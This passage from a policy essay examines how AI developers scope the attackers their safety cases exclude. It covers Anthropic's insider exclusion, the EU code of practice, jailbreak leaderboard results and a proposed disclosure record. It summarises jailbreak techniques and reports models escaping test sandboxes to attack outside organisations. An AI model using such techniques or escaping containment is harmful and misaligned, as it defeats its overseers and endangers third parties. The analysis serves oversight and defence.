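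| Anyone, at any company, with authorised access to the weights | No total given; Karnofsky thought most were at Anthropic | Yes, unless the thief had authorised access |

The last meaning keeps the group small, but Habryka's original accusation then applies again, because most people who could walk up to a server would not be sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but said he was not confident. Habryka added that if the chief executives of rival companies counted as authorised, one of them could apparently download Claude and study its design without Anthropic regarding it as a security incident.

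Habryka first contested the evidence, arguing that Anthropic could not withstand an attacker it had promised to withstand. Anthropic mainly replied that this attacker was out of scope, so it did not have to show how hard the theft would be. The dispute then became about how to define which attackers were in scope.

Greenblatt and Habryka could quote the exact words they objected to because Anthropic had published both versions of the policy, a marked-up copy of the changes, a reason and a definition. The public cannot quote the size of the attacking force that a nuclear plant is assumed to face. Karnofsky also explained publicly how he read the footnote, which revealed that his reading differed from its wording.

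They could not settle the question because Anthropic had defined "sophisticated insider" without defining "insider", and had published no headcount. Its arrangements with cloud companies were also confidential, though it disclosed in May 2025 that partners must have equivalent security controls, including "insider threat protections". This requirement transfers part of the duty to the cloud companies, but in Habryka's scenario an executive of the cloud company orders the theft. The processor makers also rely on the cloud company to guard against anyone who can open a running server. If Anthropic excludes people with that access as well, only the cloud company claims to stop them.

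Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of interpreting the policy. Employees can report possible violations through a formal channel, but Habryka used email and a public forum. ND iTC, by contrast, publishes formal answers to requests for interpretation.

Habryka would have preferred an explicit exception for major cloud companies. His second choice was a different word from "insider", and his third was a clear definition of the term. Karnofsky promised to advocate for a clarification or revision in the next version.

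### The exclusion gets a new ground

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic kept the exclusion and the access-based definition, and still did not define "insider". It moved sophisticated insiders from a footnote to the main list of excluded attackers, where readers are more likely to see them.

Anthropic also gave a different reason. In 2025 it had argued that the threats in question did not warrant protection against these insiders. In its 2026 report, it wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". A reviewer could have answered the first argument with evidence that one thief could arm many users, but that evidence does not affect the second, which is an admission about feasibility. Although both may be true, a reader of the 2026 report alone would not learn that Anthropic had once considered the protection unnecessary.

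The 2026 exclusion may also be broader than the 2025 one, which applied only to theft of weights. In 2026 Anthropic placed the list of excluded attackers below two aims, resisting theft and resisting persistent misuse, and wrote that these attackers were out of scope for "the above bullet points". Read literally, this means that ASL-3's misuse safeguards are not meant to withstand a state programme targeting Anthropic. The drafting may be careless, but nothing in the passage rules out this reading.

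The August 2026 Risk Report again excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard needed to stop them. The report lists ten security controls but redacts caveats about six without naming the six, so an outsider cannot tell whether the caveats apply to the controls that would hinder an insider.

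### Attackers by threshold in version 3

Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten the whole policy. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the single list of thieves with a description of the attackers that a developer's argument should address at each capability threshold. Anthropic says it found fixed lists of controls too rigid and now prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer should make and "what sorts of actors it should address".

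| What the AI can do | Whom the argument should address |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individual users and relatively small teams |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Commit sabotage from a position of trust | The AI systems themselves |
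| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Any user or team, including those backed by top-tier states, and malicious insiders with the highest level of access |

The first, second and fourth descriptions cover theft of weights as well as misuse of products. The last includes the people whom Anthropic excluded in 2025. At that threshold, a developer should show that malicious employees and "other insiders" would gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Its controls should cover employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". "Other insiders" might include cloud staff, but Anthropic again does not define the term.

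The security level in that row does not quite match the attackers listed there. Anthropic writes that resisting teams backed by top-tier states would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but RAND assigns those states' highest-priority operations to SL5. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by counting only attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined, the result would be close to the exception Habryka had asked for.

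Version 3 describes a broader range of attackers than Anthropic's policy did in 2025, but Anthropic commits less firmly to withstanding them. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not meet the standard, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling, and in an extreme case delete the weights. Version 3 describes the attackers in recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons continuously, but does not guarantee this. For automated research, its own plans include experimental security projects and comprehensive logs of AI development, which it would search for signs of dishonest insiders. It describes the contents of its safety roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

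Some firm promises remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model can make a strong argument of its own, Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match them.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a serious argument about what a single company should promise, but it does not make any attacker less dangerous. The change also weakens challenges like Habryka's. In 2025 he could accuse Anthropic of breaking a commitment, so Anthropic had to explain what the commitment meant. If a critic now proved that a cloud executive could steal the weights,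 that would show only that Anthropic had fallen short of a recommendation.

Version 3 gives some outsiders better access to the facts. Anthropic must commission an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. At least one reviewer sees each section with only legally necessary redactions, and the reviewers publish their disagreements with the report's key claims. The reviewers could ask how many people count as sophisticated insiders and who employs them, but the policy's list of subjects they must address does not include the choice of which attackers to exclude.

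## The EU code of practice and its duty to name threat actors

Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves it defends against by publishing a new version of its own policy. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice has less freedom to do this, because the code sets a minimum list. The code has no similar list of people who might misuse a model through its ordinary interface.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as those from weapons or cyber attacks. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter deals with these risks.

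### The thieves a signatory has to name

Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors its security is meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors". This list follows the word "including", which the glossary defines as marking a minimum, so a signatory may add groups but not remove them.

The Code's definition of a non-state external threat closely matches the outside attackers in RAND's OC3 category, with a budget of up to €1 million instead of $1 million. These attackers have major infrastructure for cyber attacks but no existing access to the target.

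The Code's definition of an insider threat is broader than the one in Anthropic's policy. It covers hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to "sensitive organisational resources", and its examples include senior managers, spies who infiltrate the company and models that copy out their own weights. It isn't limited to employees, so it arguably includes a cloud technician who can reach the machines holding the weights. It also makes no exception for the insiders with the best access, whom Anthropic excluded. A signatory that excludes them could argue that it still defends against insiders as a class, and that the Code doesn't require it to stop every one of them. The Code's specific measures against insiders are fairly modest: background checks, staff training, model isolation and checks for tampering with training data.

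The code's minimum list of threat actors doesn't include governments. A signatory has to name a foreign intelligence service only if that service counts as an "expected" actor, a term the glossary doesn't define. The signatory must consider how capable its models are and will become, which should make state attackers harder to ignore over time, but it doesn't have to disclose that it has left them out.

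The Code also exempts models from the security commitment if they are less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing them.

### Misuse without a named attacker

For misuse, the signatory must develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk and adopt safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. Neither requirement obliges the signatory to describe the attacker.

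| Part of the Code | What a signatory must state about attackers | Whom it can leave out without saying so |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios (Measure 2.2) | Nothing specific | Misuse actors outside the scenarios it considers appropriate |
| Safety mitigations (Measure 5.1) | Nothing specific | Misuse actors its safeguards are not designed to stop |
| Security Goal (Measure 6.1) | Non-state groups, insiders and other expected actors | States it does not expect to attack |
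| Reasons for proceeding, in the model report (Measure 7.2) | Nothing specific, but it must justify accepting the remaining risk | Anyone whose contribution it considers acceptable |
| Documentation, in the model report (Measure 7.3) | The Security Goal and how its measures meet it | The same actors as in the scenarios and the goal |

Other parts of the Code limit the signatory's choice indirectly. Every signatory must assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The Code describes that risk as including both lower "barriers to entry for malicious actors" and an increase in the impact they can achieve. Lower barriers mainly help novices, but the increase in impact also applies to a trained team that could already make a weapon. A signatory that modelled only novices, like the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, would have trouble showing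 that it had assessed the whole risk.

The choice of scenario also affects how hard the developer has to test. The developer's testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If the scenario involves experienced virologists, the testers have to match what virologists could get from the model. The standard would be lower for a lone student, but the Code separately requires state-of-the-art methods, which limits how much a developer can reduce testing by assuming a weak attacker.

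No clause requires a signatory to list the attackers it has excluded or justify excluding them. The closest requirement is to give a "detailed justification" for accepting the remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A regulator could argue that an excluded attacker makes the risk unacceptable. The developer chooses the conditions, so it may or may not include a useful one, such as evidence that state laboratories are getting substantial help from its model. If it included that condition and the evidence appeared, it would have to update its report.

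The Code lists specific security measures, including filtering emails for suspicious attachments, and a signatory that departs from one must justify its alternative. A developer may therefore have to explain an unusual email system without having to explain the more important decision to leave out intelligence services as threat actors.

### Who reads the answers

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models, receives the full model report. Signatories may redact only what national security law requires. They must normally send the report by the time they release the model, but the AI Office can give a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. That version must give the reasons for proceeding but need not state the Security Goal, so the AI Office may not learn which thieves the developer is trying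 to stop until three weeks after release.

The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive security and commercial information. A model report's summary must describe the risk assessment results and the protections at a high level, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to include the Security Goal. A developer could follow the Code and publish less about the thieves it excludes than Anthropic did in 2025.

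Developers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months and include a log of what changed and why. If a signatory quietly dropped a group of attackers from its Security Goal, the AI Office could spot the change by comparing the two versions, but outsiders might never see either one.

### What the Commission can do about a narrow scope

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *Article 101* lets it fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent failings. These include infringing the Act, giving misleading answers to a formal request for information, and refusing access to a model.

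The fines enforce the Act, not the Code, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Leaving state attackers out of a Security Goal would therefore not be enough to justify a fine. The Commission would have to show that the developer's risk assessment or cybersecurity fell short of what the Act requires. However, it could formally ask which attackers the developer had excluded, and a false answer could lead to a fine even if the exclusion was lawful.

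The power to evaluate models may be more useful for challenging scope. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office can use this power when a developer's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch the tests. If a developer's report considers only novices, the Commission could appoint independent biologists to test how much the model helps people like themselves. A Common Criteria evaluator, by contrast, has to take the security target's assumptions as true.

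An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt such an evaluation. The European Commission lists Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung among the panel's members. All three helped lead the working groups behind the Safety and Security chapter, so they are well placed to know what it leaves open.

Other critics have a less obvious route. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool for AI systems, a whistleblower tool for people who work with developers, and a channel for companies that build on others' models. None of these is clearly meant for an outside critic like Habryka.

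The AI Office may also settle many questions before it uses its formal powers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". For models released before August 2025, which would include Claude Opus 4, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### An enquiry about models that escaped

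The first major test of these powers concerns the Act's scope. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question is whether the models run in environments they cannot escape.

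The difficulty is that Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

Whether the exemption covers a test may depend on whether the test is defined by what the developer intended or by what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic could say that they never meant to test on anyone else's computers. But if intentions decide, a developer with a leaky test environment would escape rules that apply to a company openly running a field trial. If any accident can turn a laboratory test into a real-world one, however, developers cannot know in advance whether the exemption covers their research.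 Lawmakers and legal experts have discussed whether to amend the Act.

The Code is clearer than the Act about risks before release. It counts a model's theft of its own weights as an insider threat, requires measures such as sandboxes to reduce that risk, and recognises that developers should manage risks during development. A signatory has therefore promised some containment before release. If the Act doesn't apply to testing, though, the Commission may be unable to fine a signatory that breaks this promise.

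By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. It was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, the argument that the exemption could defeat.

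### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

Developers' own frameworks are an uneven source for the AI Office. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute an individual judgement.

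Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 54%.

Threat modelling falls under what Stelling and colleagues call risk identification. The median score in that category was 16%, and a company that combined the best practices would have scored 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyber attacks. A developer that works this way can study weapons carefully and still miss a group of people with access to its model, as Anthropic did with its feedback contractors.

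All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. This makes exclusions harder to challenge. If a developer describes its limit only as "severe" harm, a critic cannot easily show that an excluded group of attackers pushes the risk over that limit.

It was also often unclear who would answer such a challenge. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail.

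Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a framework contained a commitment. They did not assess how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, so a company could protect its models better or worse than its score suggests. Their findings are better evidence of what an outsider can hold companies to. They found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made many commitments difficult to check. The Code also relies heavily on "appropriate", though its glossary ties the word to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods.

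Stelling and colleagues also describe a Californian law, SB-53, that requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The public can therefore read more than the Code's summaries might provide. The fines could also encourage a company to promise protection against fewer attackers, because it could be fined for breaking each promise it adds.

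### An attacker chosen by outsiders

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, defines a "Minimal Standard" for safeguards against misuse in which the developer does not choose the attacker. It applies the same attacks to models from four companies. A committee similarly sets the attacker for network devices, but its members include the device makers.

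The assumed attacker uses jailbreaking techniques that are mostly available in papers, code repositories and online forums. Timm and colleagues collected 67 of them, such as asking the model to fill in the gaps in an invented technical manual, adding a false claim of authority or encoding the request. They combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks and had an experienced red-teamer design another 500. They tried the jailbreaks on harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

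| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | None found |

These results, from July 2026, are strong evidence that two of the models had weak protection against cheap, public methods. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has almost $30,000 to spend and could easily afford the $58, but would first need a toolkit like FAR.AI's. An attacker whom Claude refuses could also switch to a model with weaker protection.

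The two zeros are harder to interpret. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random tries suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations work, but that could still be 300,000. The automatic graders also missed about 24% of the successful answers in a human-checked sample. If they missed answers at that rate throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on about 73% and fall just short of the threshold.

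Timm and colleagues state that meeting the standard does not guarantee security. They explicitly exclude "dynamic" attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly adjusts a jailbreak based on the target's responses, as in the AI Security Institute's automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, those that scored zero.

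Timm and colleagues excluded dynamic attacks because they are affordable "for a handful of prompts" but too expensive to repeat across all the jailbreaks and requests in the study. That is a sound reason to leave them out of a broad comparison, but a real attacker may need only a handful of prompts and has no reason to test four companies' models. Timm and colleagues plan to cover these attacks in later versions. Until then, a developer that cites a perfect result as evidence for its own safety case would also have to account for attackers who adapt.

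## How a misuse argument could record its excluded attackers

FAR.AI states that it left out attackers who adapt their jailbreaks, and explains why. A developer could do the same for every group of attackers that its misuse argument leaves out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the same problem applies to developers' choices of which attackers to consider.

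One remedy would be to keep a record with the argument, with an entry in a fixed format for each excluded group of attackers. This is a proposal, not an existing standard, but developers and researchers already use or recommend something close to each of its parts.

### What an entry would contain

| Field | What the developer writes | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | A description that outsiders can apply | Clymer and colleagues' novice, who has less than $30,000 |
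| How many | A rough count and its source | A footnote in Anthropic's policy, which suggests that the leading weapons specialists number in the hundreds |
| Access and capability | Skill, money, time, access and AI tools, each stated separately, with the nearest published tier | Common Criteria's option of stating each factor |
| Ground and evidence | Why the argument leaves the group out, written as a claim | A claim about threat modelling in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report |
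| Who inherits the threat | A named party, and whether it has agreed | Feakins and colleagues' "risk owner" |
| What would bring the group back | An event, a number or a date | The allowance for AI progress in Buhl and colleagues' sketch |
| Changes | The old and new wording, the reason, and who moved in or out of scope | The change log in Anthropic's policy |

Readers can check a description of the excluded attackers and a count of them against each other. Habryka could not tell whether Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders" were tens of people or thousands, and even a rough published count would have shown him.

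The developer should state the reason for each exclusion as a claim in the argument, with its own evidence, like the sub-claim about government teams in the coding assistant's diagram. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report already does something similar for threats from AI systems themselves. Its argument about misaligned models has eight claims, and the seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient." A reviewer who thinks Anthropic missed a threat can dispute that claim directly.

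The history of changes needs more detail than a short log entry. In May 2026, Anthropic recorded that it had revised its threshold for new kinds of weapon "to better track the threat model of concern". That line doesn't mention that the new threshold is harder to reach.

### A trained biologist with modest funds

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose AI assistant and argues that its safeguards keep the risk of biological attacks acceptably low. The company designed the safeguards and tests around novices, so it has to record that the argument leaves out trained biologists. All the details in this entry and the next are invented.

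| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who they are | Anyone with a doctorate in microbiology or a related field, or three years' paid laboratory work in one, who acts alone and has less than $100,000 |
| How many | About 30,000 current users, estimated from a survey of occupations; others who fit could open an account |
| Access and capability | An ordinary account with all safeguards on, six months to spend, and any public AI tool. More skilled than the people in Anthropic's first weapons threshold, and much poorer than the teams in its second |
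| Ground and evidence | No significant uplift. In a two-week trial, 5 of 12 biologists with the assistant produced a workable plan for growing a harmless stand-in virus, compared with 4 of 12 without it |
| Who inherits the threat | Companies that sell synthetic DNA, which screen their orders. None has agreed |
| What would bring the group back | A trial in which the assistant raises the success rate by at least 10 percentage points, a confirmed attempt at misuse, or 1 June 2027, whichever comes first |
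| Changes | March 2026: left out people with doctorates. September 2026: also left out people with three years' laboratory work, about 18,000 users, because they did as well as the others in the trial |

A reviewer could now object that the trial is too small to support the claim. The group with the assistant did 8 percentage points better, but with only 12 people in each group, the result is compatible with an improvement of 40 points. One more success in the assisted group would have raised the difference to 17 points and brought biologists back into scope. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 10 points, the company would need about 370 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if it graded the plans in detail instead of passing or failing them.

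If the objection holds, the company has no other ground for the exclusion. It cannot rely on the DNA suppliers, because none of them has agreed to take on the threat. It would have to find better evidence, design safeguards against misuse by biologists, or state in its main claim that biologists are not covered.

The reviewer could also ask how the result compares with other developers' trials. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a public reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as one reason for his company's strong biological safeguards. He does not specify in this remark whether the participants were novices or trained biologists, so it is a reason to ask for the results but does not refute the entry.

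### A contractor with less restricted access

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who they are | People who rate the assistant's answers for outside vendors and use it without the classifiers that block questions about weapons |
| How many | 1,200 on 1 September 2026, from login records. Of these, 60 test its answers to dangerous questions |
| Access and capability | Unlimited conversations for the length of a contract, but no access to the weights. A novice's skill and money, with an insider's access |
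| Ground and evidence | Someone else's job: the vendors check identities and criminal records. The company inspected 40 staff files at two of the three vendors and found the checks complete |
| Who inherits the threat | The vendors. Two have agreed in writing. The third, which employs 300 of the contractors, has not |
| What would bring the group back | A failed inspection, more than 1,500 contractors, or 1 March 2027, whichever comes first |
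| Changes | Added in September 2026. Earlier editions did not mention contractors |

A reviewer could point out that nobody has accepted responsibility for 300 of these people, and that a criminal-record check would not stop someone planning a first offence. But the best objection is that only 60 contractors need to see how the assistant answers dangerous questions without the classifiers. If the company switched the classifiers on for the other 1,140, the excluded group would shrink by 95%, and the company could vet the remaining 60 itself. The company would find this change hard to refuse, because it can remove most of the threat without waiting for anyone else.

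A company cannot write an entry for people it has overlooked, as Anthropic overlooked its feedback contractors for eleven months. It should therefore start from its login records and check that the entries cover everyone who can use the model with fewer safeguards. If the login records show 1,900 such people and the entries cover 1,800, the company has to identify the other 100 before it signs the record. This check would reveal a forgotten group of workers, but not a thief or anyone else without a login.

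### What a public list would give attackers

The main objection to publishing such a record is that attackers could use it as a guide. The biologist entry would help them little. A malicious biologist would learn that the company had not designed its safeguards for people like her, but she would still have to get past them, and she could learn more by asking the assistant a few questions. The contractor entry is more dangerous because a malicious novice who read it would know which job to apply for. It also reveals a hazard the company has not yet fixed.

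The company could reduce this danger through graded disclosure, which means publishing a short entry, giving reviewers a fuller one, and telling the public when something is missing. For the contractors, the two versions might look like this:

| Field | Public entry | Reviewers' entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who and how many | About 1,000 contractors who use the assistant with fewer safeguards | All 1,200, by vendor and type of work, and which safeguards are off |
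| Ground and evidence | Their employers vet them | The checks that each vendor makes, and the inspection results |
| Who inherits the threat | Their employers, not all of whom have agreed | Which vendor has not agreed |
| What would bring the group back | A review by 1 March 2027 | Every condition |

The notice could say that the company has withheld details of the contractors' work and vetting because those details might help someone obtain this access, that they are important to its conclusion, and that an outside reviewer has read them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a similar statement at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four developers. It says that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers of such a notice know whether the withheld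 details matter, which people commenting on the NRC's protected list of attackers' weapons and numbers could not judge.

If the company expects to switch the classifiers on within a few weeks, it could delay the public entry until then, as long as reviewers get the full entry immediately and the delay has an end date. Graded disclosure would still leave some danger, because a novice who reads the public entry learns that some contractors have fewer safeguards, though not where they work or which employer has the weakest checks.

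Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, contains much of this arrangement. Anthropic may redact its public Risk Reports for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though often only at a "very high-level". In a full external review, the reviewer also assesses whether the stated reasons are sound, whether the redactions reasonably balance Anthropic's interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether any of them bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report. Reviewers may not reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish their concerns freely.

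These terms apply only to text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. If nobody had written anything about contractors, there would be no redaction to disclose. A record with fixed fields would help reveal such omissions, because a reader could see that a field was blank.

In a set of policy proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) suggests a more demanding test. Someone who reads only the public information should be able to understand most of the reasoning and reach a conclusion about the overall risk similar to that of someone with all the developer's information.

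### What withheld evidence did to METR's judgement

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic are evidence of how much someone who reads only the public version of a report can miss. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned models was low, but examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They published their review in October. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing.

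The following month, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

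A public reader could therefore have agreed with METR about the overall risk and still have been misled about the threshold. Anthropic's proposed test might miss this, because it requires readers to understand only most of the reasoning and to reach a similar conclusion about the overall risk. A developer that applied the test to excluded attackers should apply it to each entry as well as to the overall conclusion. Otherwise a misleading entry about contractors, for example, could still pass.

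Giving an outside reviewer access to evidence also does not fully replace publishing it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

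With graded disclosure, the public has to trust a reviewer who has seen the evidence instead of relying on the developer alone. That is an improvement if the reviewer is independent, but the public still cannot check the reviewer's reasoning. METR's reviews show that withheld evidence can change a reviewer's mind, but they concerned misaligned models and automated research, so they don't show how often this would happen for an excluded attacker.

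Reviewers who hold the fuller entries may also become targets. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Anthropic's policy proposals would forbid evaluators from copying or keeping confidential material and require security in proportion to any privileged access they have to models. Reviewers could follow the first rule by reading the fuller entries on the developer's systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, suggests this is practical.

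### Too many entries to read

Reviewers could miss the most important exclusions in a long record. Anthropic's August Risk Report already runs to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's November assessment, which covered a single subject, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. No reviewer could examine every entry in a 40-entry record that closely.

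The company could list its exclusions in order of importance, using the criteria Barrett and colleagues propose for ranking defeaters. These are how much each defeater could reduce confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve. For the invented assistant, the contractor entry would probably come first, because the objection to it is likely to hold up and the company can resolve most of it by changing settings. The biologist entry may matter more to the total risk, but settling it would take a large and expensive trial.

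A summary page could then list the top five entries, with the rest in an appendix. It would also need a combined figure for the appendix, since small risks add up. If 35 minor groups each added 0.3 expected deaths a year, the total would be 10.5, which is most of a threshold of 15. Where the company cannot estimate a figure, it should say so on the summary page.

Ranking makes the record readable, but the order may be wrong. The company would do the ranking, using estimates that may be as weak as the ones behind the exclusions. An outside reviewer should therefore be able to move an entry from the appendix to the summary, even if the company disagrees.

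### Reviewers who can only comment

A reviewer with a strong objection may still be unable to make the company act on it. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. SE Gyges also quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company or with family, romantic or shared living ties to its staff, but does not mention friendships.

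The policy's timetable also weakens external reviewers. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of that submission, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may therefore be commenting on a decision the two executives have already made. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the trust consider the report.

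Comments can still have some effect. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. A better-supported report is useful, but a company can improve its wording without changing its safeguards. The invented company, for example, could rewrite its reasons for excluding contractors and still leave the classifiers off for them.

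The company could give comments more force by promising to answer every objection to an entry within 30 days and to mark the public entry as disputed until the reviewer withdraws the objection. Customers, journalists, regulators and the company's own staff would then know that a dispute existed, and staff may be able to press the point internally. Under version 3.4, at least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports. The company could still ignore a reviewer, but doing so would be embarrassing.

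Only someone with legal power could require a change. Anthropic's policy proposals include options for a government agency to fine developers, stop them from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent overreach, one option would let the agency act only on a fixed list of violations: missing documents, an unsuitable evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluation, and a finding that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

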